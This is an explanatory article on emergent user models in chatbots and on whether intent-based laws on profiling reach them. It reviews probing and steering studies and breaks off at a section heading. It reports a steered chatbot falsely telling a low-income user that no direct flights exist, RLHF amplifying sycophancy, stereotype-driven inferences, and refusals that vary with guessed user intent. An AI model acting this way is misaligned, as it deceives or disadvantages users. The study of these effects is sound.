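# Intent-based rules on user modelling when language models model their users unprompted

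## What is an emergent user model, and what is an intent-based rule?

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. From ordinary conversation, a language model can often infer a user's rough age, sex, education, income and mood. Users seldom state these things, and often no engineer set the model to infer them.

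A language model's *user model* is its internal representation of the person it is talking to, whether accurate or not. A user model is *emergent* if it arises from general training without anyone intending to build it.

Laws on profiling and manipulation developed mostly around companies that deliberately study their customers. Many of these laws contain *intent-based rules*, which apply only if someone had a certain purpose, such as predicting or exploiting users. An emergent user model can lead to the treatment such a rule forbids even though nobody had that purpose. How serious this problem is depends partly on how the models work and partly on how each rule is worded.

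Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) brought the term to language models in *The System Model and the User Model*. They compared chatbots with the screen in a Tesla, which shows the cars and pedestrians that the software has detected. Tesla's engineers decided that the software should track those things. Viégas and Wattenberg conjectured that neural networks also contain models of their surroundings that no engineer put there, and that a chatbot's model of its user would be among the most important. At the time, they had no specific evidence of a user model in any large system. Other user models are built deliberately, so they are not emergent. Google Research's *USER-LLM*, for instance, condenses a person's past interactions into a set of numbers and supplies them to the language model.

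### Why a text predictor guesses at its user

Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the model quotes a rate in euros. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and points to two signs that the answer rests on an inference about the user. The model behaves consistently, answering Paris when asked for "the capital". Its answers also change with the cue, so that a mention of Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing produces Japanese answers instead. Nobody wrote a rule that ties the Eiffel Tower to the euro. The inference may be wrong. An American on holiday in Paris could use a rate in euros, but directions to a French licensing office would not help them.

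The habit comes from the training task. Authors are fairly consistent people, so whoever can guess the author can better guess the next word. In symbols, with the sum running over all possible authors:

P(next | text so far) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next | author, text so far)

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed this in a toy world. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. Some believe only the statements in a set A, some only those in a set B, and some believe everything in both. Each article has one author. Suppose A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and an article opens with five A-statements. An A-believer always opens this way, while an author who believes everything does so one time in 32. The odds are therefore 32 to 1 that the author is an A-believer, and the next statement comes from A with a probability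 of about 98.5%, compared with the 50% that a predictor would give if it ignored authors.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, without labels for who wrote which. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state early in an article with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-believers' articles, it produced A-believers' text 89% of the time. So the network represented the author and wrote accordingly. Real text is much messier, but Andreas also recounts a 2017 experiment in which a network learned to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. Although the training data did not include star ratings, one of the network's internal units predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting that unit to a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network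 wrote.

The 2024 essay *Language Models Model Us* describes the first stage of training as learning to understand unknown authors well enough to predict their text. On this view, a chatbot's user is one more author. The essay also gives the best argument for letting models model their users, which is that an eight-year-old and a physics postgraduate need different explanations of gravity.

Developers then train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot towards answers with a high predicted score. Raters differ in what they know and like, and they tend to prefer answers that suit them. Choi and colleagues argue that this naturally leads chatbots to form user models, since a chatbot needs one to tailor its answers.

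Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are mistaken. In the idealised case, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with a probability

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β · r(x, y))

where π_base is the model before this stage, r is the learned reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. If the push is gentle, the frequency of any feature of the answers changes by roughly β times the covariance between that feature and the reward. A feature that earns more reward on average becomes more common. Shapira and colleagues had agreement in mind, but the theorem holds for any bounded feature, including "suits what the prompt reveals about this user".

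For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the change in frequency scales with p(1 − p), where p is the feature's frequency in the original model. If that model never tailored an answer, human ratings could not make tailoring more common. Text prediction produces some tailored answers, and training on human ratings can then make them more frequent.

The evidence that raters reward tailored answers is rather modest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer. In three collections of human ratings, the more agreeable answer beat the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference was often strongest where agreeing was correct. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate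 agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. Agreement is only one way of tailoring, so these figures don't show how much raters reward an answer that suits their income or education.

### Activations, probes and steering

Behaviour alone does not prove that a model contains a representation of its user. Portuguese speakers often have to choose a masculine or feminine form for the person they address. Viégas and Wattenberg describe a conversation in which ChatGPT used masculine forms until the user mentioned wearing a dress, and then switched. They concede that a hypothetical giant table of word statistics would do the same. They later wrote in *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) that ChatGPT appears to model gender in every language, and that Portuguese merely makes it visible. Researchers have to look inside the model to check such a claim.

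As a model reads and writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers, called the model's *activations*, change with every conversation, whereas the model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. In Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta, each list has 5,120 numbers. Nobody labels them, and no single number has to stand for "age" or "income".

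A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated thousands of conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or social class. They appended an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. The probe multiplies each of the 5,120 numbers in these activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training finds weights that give the right answer on the labelled conversations. If the probe also succeeds on conversations not used in training, the activations contained the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

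*Steering* means changing the activations on purpose to see whether the model's answers change. The usual method adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations x, giving x + N·v, without changing the parameters. Researchers can take v from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average activations for two groups of examples, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains. Adding the same vector can have different effects in different contexts, because the model's later computations also depend on the original x.

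Chen and colleagues asked their chatbot about transport to Hawaii, and it suggested direct and connecting flights. When they steered its user model to low socioeconomic status and asked again, it said no direct flights were available.

That result is striking but narrow. It is a single example from a model that is now very old, and the researchers intervened strongly, at strength N = 8 across ten layers. The experiment shows that a model's representation of the user's class can change what it tells the user about flights, but not that a real user's phrasing would shift that representation enough to have this effect.

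### Encoding, using, stating and storing

People who worry that chatbots "know" things about them often use the word for four separate steps at once. A model can take one step without the others, and the rules on profiling and manipulation do not treat them all the same way.

A model *encodes* a trait if the trait can be recovered from its activations. Probes test only for this. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a successful probe shows that the information is available, not that the model uses it. This distinction is old in the field, and Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the method's limitations at length.

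A model *uses* a trait if the trait changes its answers. When the model inferred the trait from cues and the user never stated it, this is called *implicit personalisation*. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, define it as inferring a user's background from the prompt and tailoring the response to it. The cues can be very slight. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a mention of Kwanzaa, the slang phrase "no cap" and a question about playground games. To find out what a model assumes, Choi and colleagues ask it questions whose answers depend on the trait, such as where to renew a driving licence, rather than asking about the trait directly. The assumption about the user that shows in the answers is the model's *revealed belief*, so a reply that sends the user to an office in Tokyo reveals a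 belief about where the user lives.

Some models can adapt to a user's gender when told it, but do not reliably do so when they only hear the user's voice. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that take spoken questions. The models made limited use of the speaker's apparent age and gender, and their answers resembled those they gave to the same questions in writing. When the researchers stated the speaker's gender explicitly, every model adapted with high accuracy. Part of the gap may arise because the models sometimes misclassified voices.

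A model *states* a trait if it mentions the trait in its answer or in the written reasoning that many current models produce first. Models often use a trait without stating it. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models the names and e-mail addresses of various people and then set tasks on which the person's identity should make no difference. When the user was a well-known AI researcher, Claude reported slightly less confidence that it would act as it had just said it would (1.4 percentage points less on average, and 5 points less for the researcher who leads the training of Claude's character). Its reasoning mentioned who the user was in 118 of 14,066 trials. The experimenters supplied the identity, so the study does not test whether models infer traits from wording, but it does show that a trait's absence from the reasoning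 is weak evidence that the model did not use it.

A model or the software around it *stores* a trait if it keeps the trait after the conversation ends. Many assistants now keep memory files, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a memory system that accumulates facts about its user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that condense a person's history into a retained user model that shapes later choices. The ordinary interface does not display this model, but some of its contents can be inferred from the agents' choices. Storage also makes it harder to distinguish what a user said from what the software guessed. A month after a guess about income is saved in a memory file, it will look exactly like something the user mentioned. *Tailored to you* (2026) separates personalising on supplied information from "second-order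 personalising", in which a model acts on its own inferences about the user. Its experiment covered only supplied information, and the paper calls the omission of second-order personalising an important gap.

### What sets a rule off

Legal rules also differ in what triggers them. For emergent user models, the trigger matters more than the rule's subject, because two rules against the same harm can give opposite results if one depends on purpose and the other on outcome.

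An intent-based rule applies only when someone acts with a particular purpose. For example, a Texas law in force since January 1, 2026 forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence against others or crime. It also forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Law360's *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation* points out that a worse outcome for a protected group does not by itself prove a violation.

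A *knowledge-based rule* applies if someone knew, or should have known, a certain fact. Under product liability law in many places, a manufacturer has to pay if it knew or should have known of a danger and gave no warning. The words "should have known" are important because they prevent a company that avoided looking for the danger from using its ignorance as a defence.

An *effect-based rule* applies because of what happened or was likely to happen, whatever anyone intended. The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation is partly effect-based. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists "the objective or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour as one of the ban's conditions. Another condition concerns the techniques used, and one kind is "purposefully manipulative", so a single article can combine triggers based on intent and effect.

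A *processing-based rule* applies whenever personal data are handled in a certain way, regardless of purpose or result. The best-known example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The Texas act also contains a smaller one, which, according to Alston Privacy, requires companies that process data for others to help protect personal information that an AI system processes.

Intent is much harder to prove than an outcome, but lawmakers have several reasons to require it. The oldest is blame. Most people think deliberate harm deserves a harsher response, and the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes observed in 1881 that even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked. A rule based on intent also gives fair warning, because a company can hardly have a forbidden purpose without noticing, whereas it might cross a line drawn by outcomes long before anyone has counted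 them. Finally, requiring intent exempts accidental harm, which lawmakers value when they want people to keep building things. The official analysis of the Texas bill shows this trade-off. Witnesses had told the Texas Legislature that unchecked AI systems may "inadvertently" compromise privacy and perpetuate bias. The sponsor wanted to protect the public and also to encourage AI development in the state, and the resulting bans on manipulation and discrimination cover the intentional cases.

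All three reasons assume that someone could have chosen whether to form the purpose. That assumption is fair for a kick, but less obviously fair for a representation that training produced as a by-product.

### A travel assistant and a user with a low income

The following example will be used to test each rule. A travel company offers a booking chatbot. The company is the *deployer*, because it uses an AI system in its own service. The *provider* is the company that developed the language model and put it on the market. A user asks for flights to Honolulu in March. She mentions that she has been saving since the summer, has to swap two night shifts to get away, and would like to pay in instalments. She has a low income but does not say so.

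1. In version 1, the travel company builds an income classifier. It trains the classifier on past customers, runs it on her messages and sets her offers by the result.
2. In version 2, nobody builds anything of the kind. The company connects a general-purpose model to its flight database and instructs it to be helpful. The model infers a low income from her wording and leaves out better options, among them a direct flight that costs little more than the connection it recommends.
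3. In version 3, the model encodes the same inference, and a probe would find it. Her answers are the same as anyone else's.

She may see the same screen in version 1, with the classifier, as in version 2, with the unprompted inference, and in both she spends an avoidable nine hours in an airport. In version 1, however, the company's files contain a specification, a training set and probably some e-mails about margins, from which a court can reconstruct a purpose. In version 2, the company has only a record of the conversation, which doesn't mention income.

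Version 2 is also harder to judge on the merits. Many people who are saving up want to see the cheapest fare first, and an assistant that ignored every hint about money would be a poor one. Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. She might well endorse a list with the cheap fares at the top, but she would be unlikely to endorse the removal of a flight she could afford, let alone being told that no such flight exists, as Chen and colleagues' steered chatbot told its user.

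In version 3, where the inference stays inside the model, there is no purpose and no effect on her, so a rule can cover it only through how her data is handled or what the companies should have known. It is also hard to be sure that a system belongs in version 3, because testers can confirm that her answers are the same only for the questions they have tried. An assistant may treat her like everyone else when she asks about flights, but leave out the better policy when she asks about travel insurance.

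## Do language models form user models that nobody asked for?

Version 2 of the travel example assumes that a model will infer a low income from remarks about night shifts and instalments, even though nobody asked it to. Researchers first showed that language models can guess such things when asked. Testing whether models also do so unasked is harder, and the best-known early evidence was weaker than it first looked.

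### Guesses on request

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave several language models Reddit posts and compared the models' guesses about the posters with what human investigators could work out. Larger models consistently guessed better. *Language Models Model Us*, which recounts that work, tested GPT-3.5 on self-descriptions by people who used the dating site OkCupid in 2012. Most of the experiments covered 300 people. For each person, the model received about 300 words of the profile and had to answer a question such as whether the writer was male or female.

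| Trait | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 | Brier score, baseline | Brier score, GPT-3.5 | Brier score, GPT-3.5 calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexuality | 93.0% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

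The baseline uses only how common each answer is among the users. The Brier score measures how good the model's probabilities were. For each author, it is the sum of the squared differences between the probability of each possible answer and the truth (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others). Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 2 for one who is always certain and always wrong.

GPT-3.5 did well on gender, ethnicity and education. On sexuality it did worse than always guessing "straight", which was correct for 93% of these users. Its guesses about age and sexuality still contained information. When the experimenters adjusted its probabilities to match how often it had been right, its scores on both traits beat the baseline.

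Two checks make the gender result more convincing. Removing profiles that contained giveaway words lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. Accuracy was still 80% on essays students wrote about set topics, where people say less about themselves.

In every trial, someone asked the model for the trait, so these results show only that models can infer traits when asked. A person who can place an accent when asked may not think about accents while giving directions to a stranger. Similarly, a chatbot might not infer its user's traits while looking up flights.

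### Chen and colleagues' probes

Chen and colleagues probed the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B to find out what a model represents when nobody asks. Their probes identified the user's age group in 98% of conversations, gender in 94%, education level in 96% and socioeconomic status in 97%.

They obtained those figures after appending the unfinished sentence about the user, which prompts the model to guess. They also trained "control" probes for steering, which read the activations at the end of the user's own message. These were right 91% to 96% of the time. The control probes matter more for emergent user models, because nothing in the conversation prompted the model to infer the trait.

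However, the users in these conversations were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat. *Language Models Model Us* reports that when 19 real people chatted with the system, the probes' average accuracy rose from about 55% at the start to about 80% as the conversations went on. The group was small, and participants could see the probes' readings as they typed, which may have changed how they wrote.

Viégas (2024), who worked on the probes, raised the main doubt about them in a talk to physicists and AI researchers. If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce", the probe for socioeconomic status classifies the user as wealthy, but it may be responding to a word for something expensive rather than to the user's wealth. She called this the choice between a world model and a word model.

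### How much the wording gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the probes' success the words alone could explain. Garg trained a classifier on the same role-played conversations without a language model, using only counts of words, pairs of words and short strings of letters. It identified the four traits with 92% to 98% accuracy, almost the same as the probes.

Garg proposes that researchers read every probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is the best score that a simple description of the input allows, such as its word counts. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The *headroom* is the gap between them, and a probe earns credit only for the part of the gap that it covers:

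headroom = ceiling − floor

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For a numerical quantity T and a simple description O, the floor is 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T), the fraction of the variance in T that O accounts for. The ceiling is the same expression with the full input in place of O. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead and sets the ceiling to 1 because nobody can calculate the true ceiling.

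For gender, the floor is 0.92 and Chen and colleagues' probe scored 0.94. The probe therefore recovered 0.02 of the 0.08 headroom (1 − 0.92), or 25%. (Garg gets 27% using unrounded figures.) The 25% is uncertain because the floor is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.94. If the true floor is 0.89, the probe recovered about 45% of the headroom, and if it is 0.94, the probe recovered none.

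The results for the other traits look no better. All four probes that used the appended sentence scored within the floor's margin of error, and all four control probes scored below the floor's central estimate. When Garg trained the word counter on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so part of what it had learned was the writing style of the model that played the user, rather than anything about the user.

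The role-players had instructions to display a trait, and they displayed it so clearly that in Chen and colleagues' own check, GPT-4 could identify the intended gender from the text 93% of the time. When a trait is that obvious, a word counter and a probe will both find it, so comparing the two doesn't show what else the language model has inferred. Garg therefore concludes that the old scores neither establish that Llama 2 has a user model nor rule it out.

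Chen and colleagues' steering experiment with flights doesn't depend on the accuracy figures, but it doesn't establish that the language model forms a model of the user, because steering it towards "cheap things" might have changed its answer in the same way.

Other probes that Garg examined passed the test. Researchers had trained them to tell true statements from false ones using comparisons of numbers, then tested them on Spanish-English translations. The probes were right about the translations 97% of the time, while a word counter trained the same way was right 49% of the time, about chance. The word patterns that help with number comparisons don't help with translations, so the probes must have been using something in the model. A similar test could provide better evidence of user models by training a probe on one kind of cue and testing it on another.

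More role-play does not help with this. *What Kind of User Are You* (Chen, 2025), a follow-up by the lead author of the original probe study, covers several open chatbots but still relies on role-played users because data from real ones are scarce.

### From stated traits to hints

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separated what users state about themselves from what they only hint at. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, a simulated user either gives a neutral greeting or states a trait, such as being 16 years old. The user then asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six more rounds. Some items are neutral, such as bread, while others fit a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

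The researchers trained their probes only on the opening lines, with an extra category for users who had stated nothing. Those lines never mention miso soup, so a word counter trained on them could not use the soup to classify a user. If a probe's reading changes when the soup is mentioned, the language model must have supplied the connection between the soup and the category.

The readings changed by very different amounts in different models. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe classed 7.4% of users as Asian after neutral conversations and 98.8% after stereotypically Asian ones. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The readings changed least in the third model, OLMo 2 7B.

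Asking the models directly revealed almost none of this. When the simulated user asked "What is my race?" or something similar, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of their answers. Indirect questions revealed more. For example, after a stereotypically Asian conversation, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival of their culture, and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

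Stereotyped hints sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. Neplenbroek and colleagues had some users state one identity and then mention things associated with another. For users who said they were white or non-binary, and for users whose interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic, the probes on Gemma identified the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated one in only 24% to 39%. The probes on Llama matched stated identities much more often, but still gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also shifted towards the stereotyped gender, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

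This is much better evidence than the role-played conversations, but it doesn't fully answer Viégas's question. A mention of miso soup could activate something like "Asian" inside the model without the model connecting it to the user. The festival story suggests that Llama did make the connection in that case. Six stereotyped items in a row are also a strong cue, and the researchers read the activations after adding a sentence about the user's trait, as Chen and colleagues had done.

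Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, designed their probes to distinguish the user's traits from other words in the prompt. In their 2,500 training prompts, users state their gender, race and class and also mention somebody who differs from them. A poor woman might mention her rich neighbour, so a probe has to learn which traits belong to the user. The probes still worked on harder examples, such as a pregnant user who describes how a poor Black man gave her his seat. The researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt, without adding a sentence about the user.

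They then gave four open models new prompts in which users mentioned only a name, a job or a preference. The models were Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo 2 1B from the United States. Given a random pair of first names, one typically female and one typically male, the probe on Magistral ranks them correctly 98.9% of the time. For pairs of surnames, one most common among Black Americans and one most common among white Americans, the figure is 98.4%.

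Jobs had a more graded effect. The more women work in an occupation, the more "female" was the models' representation of a user who mentioned having it. In the three larger models, the rank correlation with US employment statistics was between 0.79 and 0.87, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Class was harder to infer. The correlation between a job's hourly pay and the probe's reading of the user's class was 0.70 for GPT-OSS but only 0.43 for Magistral and 0.40 for Qwen.

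GPT-OSS also linked tastes to class less accurately than to gender or race. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans had rated 59 items, such as foods, sports and vehicles, by the kind of person they associate with them. GPT-OSS ranked pairs of items in the same order as the survey about 80% of the time for gender and race, but 68% of the time for class. For clothes and music, its class rankings were barely better than chance (51% and 53%). The low income of the woman in the travel example is therefore the kind of trait that these models infer least reliably.

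OLMo's training text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could look for the source of the associations. They sampled passages that mention someone doing a job and estimated what share of these people were women. That share correlated at 0.80 with the gender that the model associated with a user in the same job. For sports, the correlation was 0.78. They point out that this is only a correlation. Still, the result is what we would expect if user models are a by-product of learning to predict text. It also seems unlikely that anyone deliberately taught a French and a Chinese model the stereotypes found in an American survey.

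The main weakness is that the prompts are artificial. Real users sometimes say "I work as a nanny", but more often they paste in an e-mail and ask for a politer version.

### What models assume about real users

In real conversations, training a probe to predict users' true traits may be the wrong approach, because a language model can be wrong about its user and its answers will follow what it assumes. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, therefore tried to predict the model's revealed belief, meaning the trait its answers assume. To measure this, they sampled several answers to a request that depends on the trait, had another language model judge which trait each answer assumes, and averaged the judgements.

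They built a *decoder* to predict these beliefs from activations. It is a copy of the language model, trained further to answer plain questions about activations they insert into it, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They generated up to 109,000 training examples with the hint in one place and the user's question in another. For example, hidden instructions might state that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. The decoder receives only the activations from the user's question. The wording of that question doesn't reveal how often the user exercises, so the decoder can succeed only if the language model has carried the hint forward to the question, where it becomes relevant.

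Choi and colleagues then tried the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and people who had filled in a survey about themselves. Measuring revealed beliefs was difficult because the request can sway the answer. When asked to "write a story about me", Llama 3.1 nearly always made the main character a woman, whoever the user was. They found workable requests only for gender, and only for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. One asked for a realistic Wikipedia infobox about the user and the other for an obituary. They kept the conversations in which both requests produced the same gender.

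The decoder's reading matched the user's actual gender in 61% of cases, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief in 73% of cases. A probe trained on the true genders of PRISM users predicted revealed beliefs less well than the decoder did. These results suggest that the decoder was reading the model's own assumption, but they don't prove it. A model's assumptions about gender may follow crude cues in the wording, which a word counter could also learn, and the researchers did not compare the decoder with one.

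The 61% is far below the 94% that Chen and colleagues' probe achieved when identifying gender in role-played conversations. The signal is much weaker with real people, and whatever the 8-billion-parameter Llama assumes about their gender, a decoder that reads it is often wrong about the person.

There is firmer evidence that such assumptions have effects inside the model. Choi and colleagues identified the individual units in Llama's network that most influenced which country it assigned to a user, such as one who says they can't start the day without a bowl of kimchi stew. They found 14 units for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they turned up the units for France, Llama became more likely to give France as the user's country. The decoder's reading also shifted, although it had not been trained on such edits.

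### Belief Self-Distillation

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with real chats on a larger scale, using about 27,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. They also used about 31,000 prompts that other researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. They studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3). For each conversation, they gave the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including gender, income, mood and intent, and recorded the probability of each answer. They varied the wording and the order of the options so that neither would determine the result.

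Their method then squeezes these beliefs through a bottleneck. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads the conversation. A learned matrix A compresses its activations h at one layer into a list v of 128 numbers, a thirty-second of the original length. A second copy, the student, sees only the multiple-choice question. Another learned matrix, B, adds the compressed list to the student's own activations h′:

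v = A·h

new h′ = h′ + B·v

Training adjusts only A and B, until the student's answers resemble those the model gives when its input includes the whole conversation. The student never receives the conversation as input, so any information it has about the user must pass through those 128 numbers.

The compressed list preserved most of what probes could read from the full activations, and it worked well for steering. On Llama, changing the list in the direction of a different trait flipped 78% of the model's answers about that trait. The same method flipped 21% when applied to the uncompressed activations, and random changes flipped 13%. However, edits to the list also flipped 37% of answers about untargeted traits, so changing a model's assumption about a user's gender is likely to change its other assumptions too.

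Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on prompts with explicit cues about the user do poorly on natural conversations, which is a problem for much of the earlier work. They put such cues in front of ordinary tasks and trained probes on the resulting activations, as Neplenbroek and colleagues had done. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, weights rare and common groups equally, and has a maximum of 1. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new prompts of the same kind, but 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72.

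That casts doubt on every probe trained on stated traits, including those of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, though perhaps less than it seems to. For natural conversations, this test treats the model's multiple-choice answers as correct, and Neplenbroek and colleagues had found that answers to direct questions hardly change in response to hints that clearly affect other answers. The two kinds of probe may therefore partly measure different things. Still, a near-perfect score on users who state their traits doesn't guarantee that a probe works on users who don't.

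Only about a fifth of each compressed list is specific to the person. The rest is the same for everybody and corresponds to a default user, who is a European man with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions. The models were confident only about the good intentions. Holmov and colleagues think the default probably reflects the conversations they used.

What a model assumes about its user also seems to depend on how it is tested. Llama 3.1 8B assumed a male user by default when answering their multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 3.1 assumed a female one when Choi and colleagues asked it for a story. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' neutral conversations, Llama and Gemma drifted towards assuming that the user was a child. A model may therefore not hold a single picture of its user, and its assumptions can vary with the task.

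The three models nevertheless organise their users in similar ways. Holmov and colleagues set the default aside and compared which users each model represents as alike. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, pairs of models scored between 0.73 and 0.79, and shuffled data scored 0.01. They also transferred one model's lists to another after rotating them to fit. Where the two models' beliefs about a user differed, the transfer gave the receiving model the other's belief in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% after a random rotation.

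Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI trained these models separately. Unless all three somehow chose the same representation, the similarity must come from something the models share, such as similar training text and the same basic task. It may be partly an artefact of asking every model the same 13 questions, but the result fits an emergent user model better than a designed one.

### Claude models

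All the studies of activations so far used open models, whose activations anyone can inspect. For Anthropic's Claude, outsiders depend on what the company publishes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Claude model as a pair. One turns an activation into a short written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The researchers trained such pairs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

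Nobody told the describing copy to mention the user, but its descriptions still included traits such as gender or occupation when the context allowed someone to infer them. A probe for gender, by contrast, always returns a gender, because its designers chose in advance what to look for. However, the describing copy is itself a capable language model, so it could be inferring these traits from other information in the activation, and the original model may never have inferred them.

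During testing, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly described the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was really Russian. These descriptions appeared before the user mentioned vodka, the only plausible cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. In all five conversations the researchers examined, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model switched to it and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

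The cause was a mistake in the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs learns to look for signs that an English prompt was originally in another language. The model made a false assumption about the user that visibly affected its answer, though nobody had wanted it to guess anyone's native language.

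The descriptions are unreliable in detail. Many make false claims about the text the model has just read, for example by naming a king who does not appear in it. General themes are right more often than specifics, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. The researchers could check these patterns only for claims about the text. No one can directly check what Opus 4.6 assumed about a user, so the researchers confirmed the Russian case by changing the prompt and searching the training data.

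### Small open models and frontier models

There is good evidence that names, jobs and tastes change how open models with up to about 24 billion parameters internally represent the user, even when nobody asks about the user. The evidence is strongest for gender and race, weaker for class, and weakest for real conversations, where the models' assumptions are faint, often wrong and sensitive to how researchers measure them.

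These assumptions may be harder to detect in larger models. Choi and colleagues found that asking Llama for a PRISM user's gender worked much worse with the 70-billion-parameter version than with the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model answered correctly in 26% of cases when it could answer freely and in 6% with multiple choice, while the decoder was right in 47%. They suspect that direct questions become less reliable as models become more capable. A larger model may still represent a user's gender even when it declines to name it.

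Frontier models can almost certainly infer users' traits, since GPT-3.5 could already do so from 300 words of a dating profile. The evidence that they do it unprompted is weaker. Anthropic's own work on Claude offers convincing individual cases but doesn't measure how often Claude guesses a user's income or how often it guesses correctly. There is also behavioural evidence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", yet its advice varied with the sport listed in the user's stored memory. Without access to the activations, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-5 had inferred a gender or had only linked certain sports with certain jobs.

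## Do hidden user models change how people are treated?

In the travel example, the woman loses a direct flight only if the assistant acts on its guess about her income. To find out whether models act on such guesses, researchers have to compare how the models treat different users. Researchers have found differences that range from negligible to dangerous.

### Refusals and the user's supposed intent

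The most direct test is to change the user model and nothing else. Holmov and colleagues, who found a way to read and edit a language model's representation of its user, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and a set of harmful requests. When they shifted the representation of the user's intent from hostile towards well-meaning, the model refused noticeably fewer of the same requests, though it still refused most of them. Changing the representation of the user's gender had little more effect than a random change, so the drop in refusals was not just a result of disturbing the network.

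The model's decision to help therefore depends partly on who it thinks is asking. This could make it less likely to help people whose innocent questions sound suspicious, though the experiment did not test that. The experiment also covered only one small model, and the researchers changed the model's belief about the user by altering its internal state directly. An ordinary conversation may change that belief much less.

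### Well-known names

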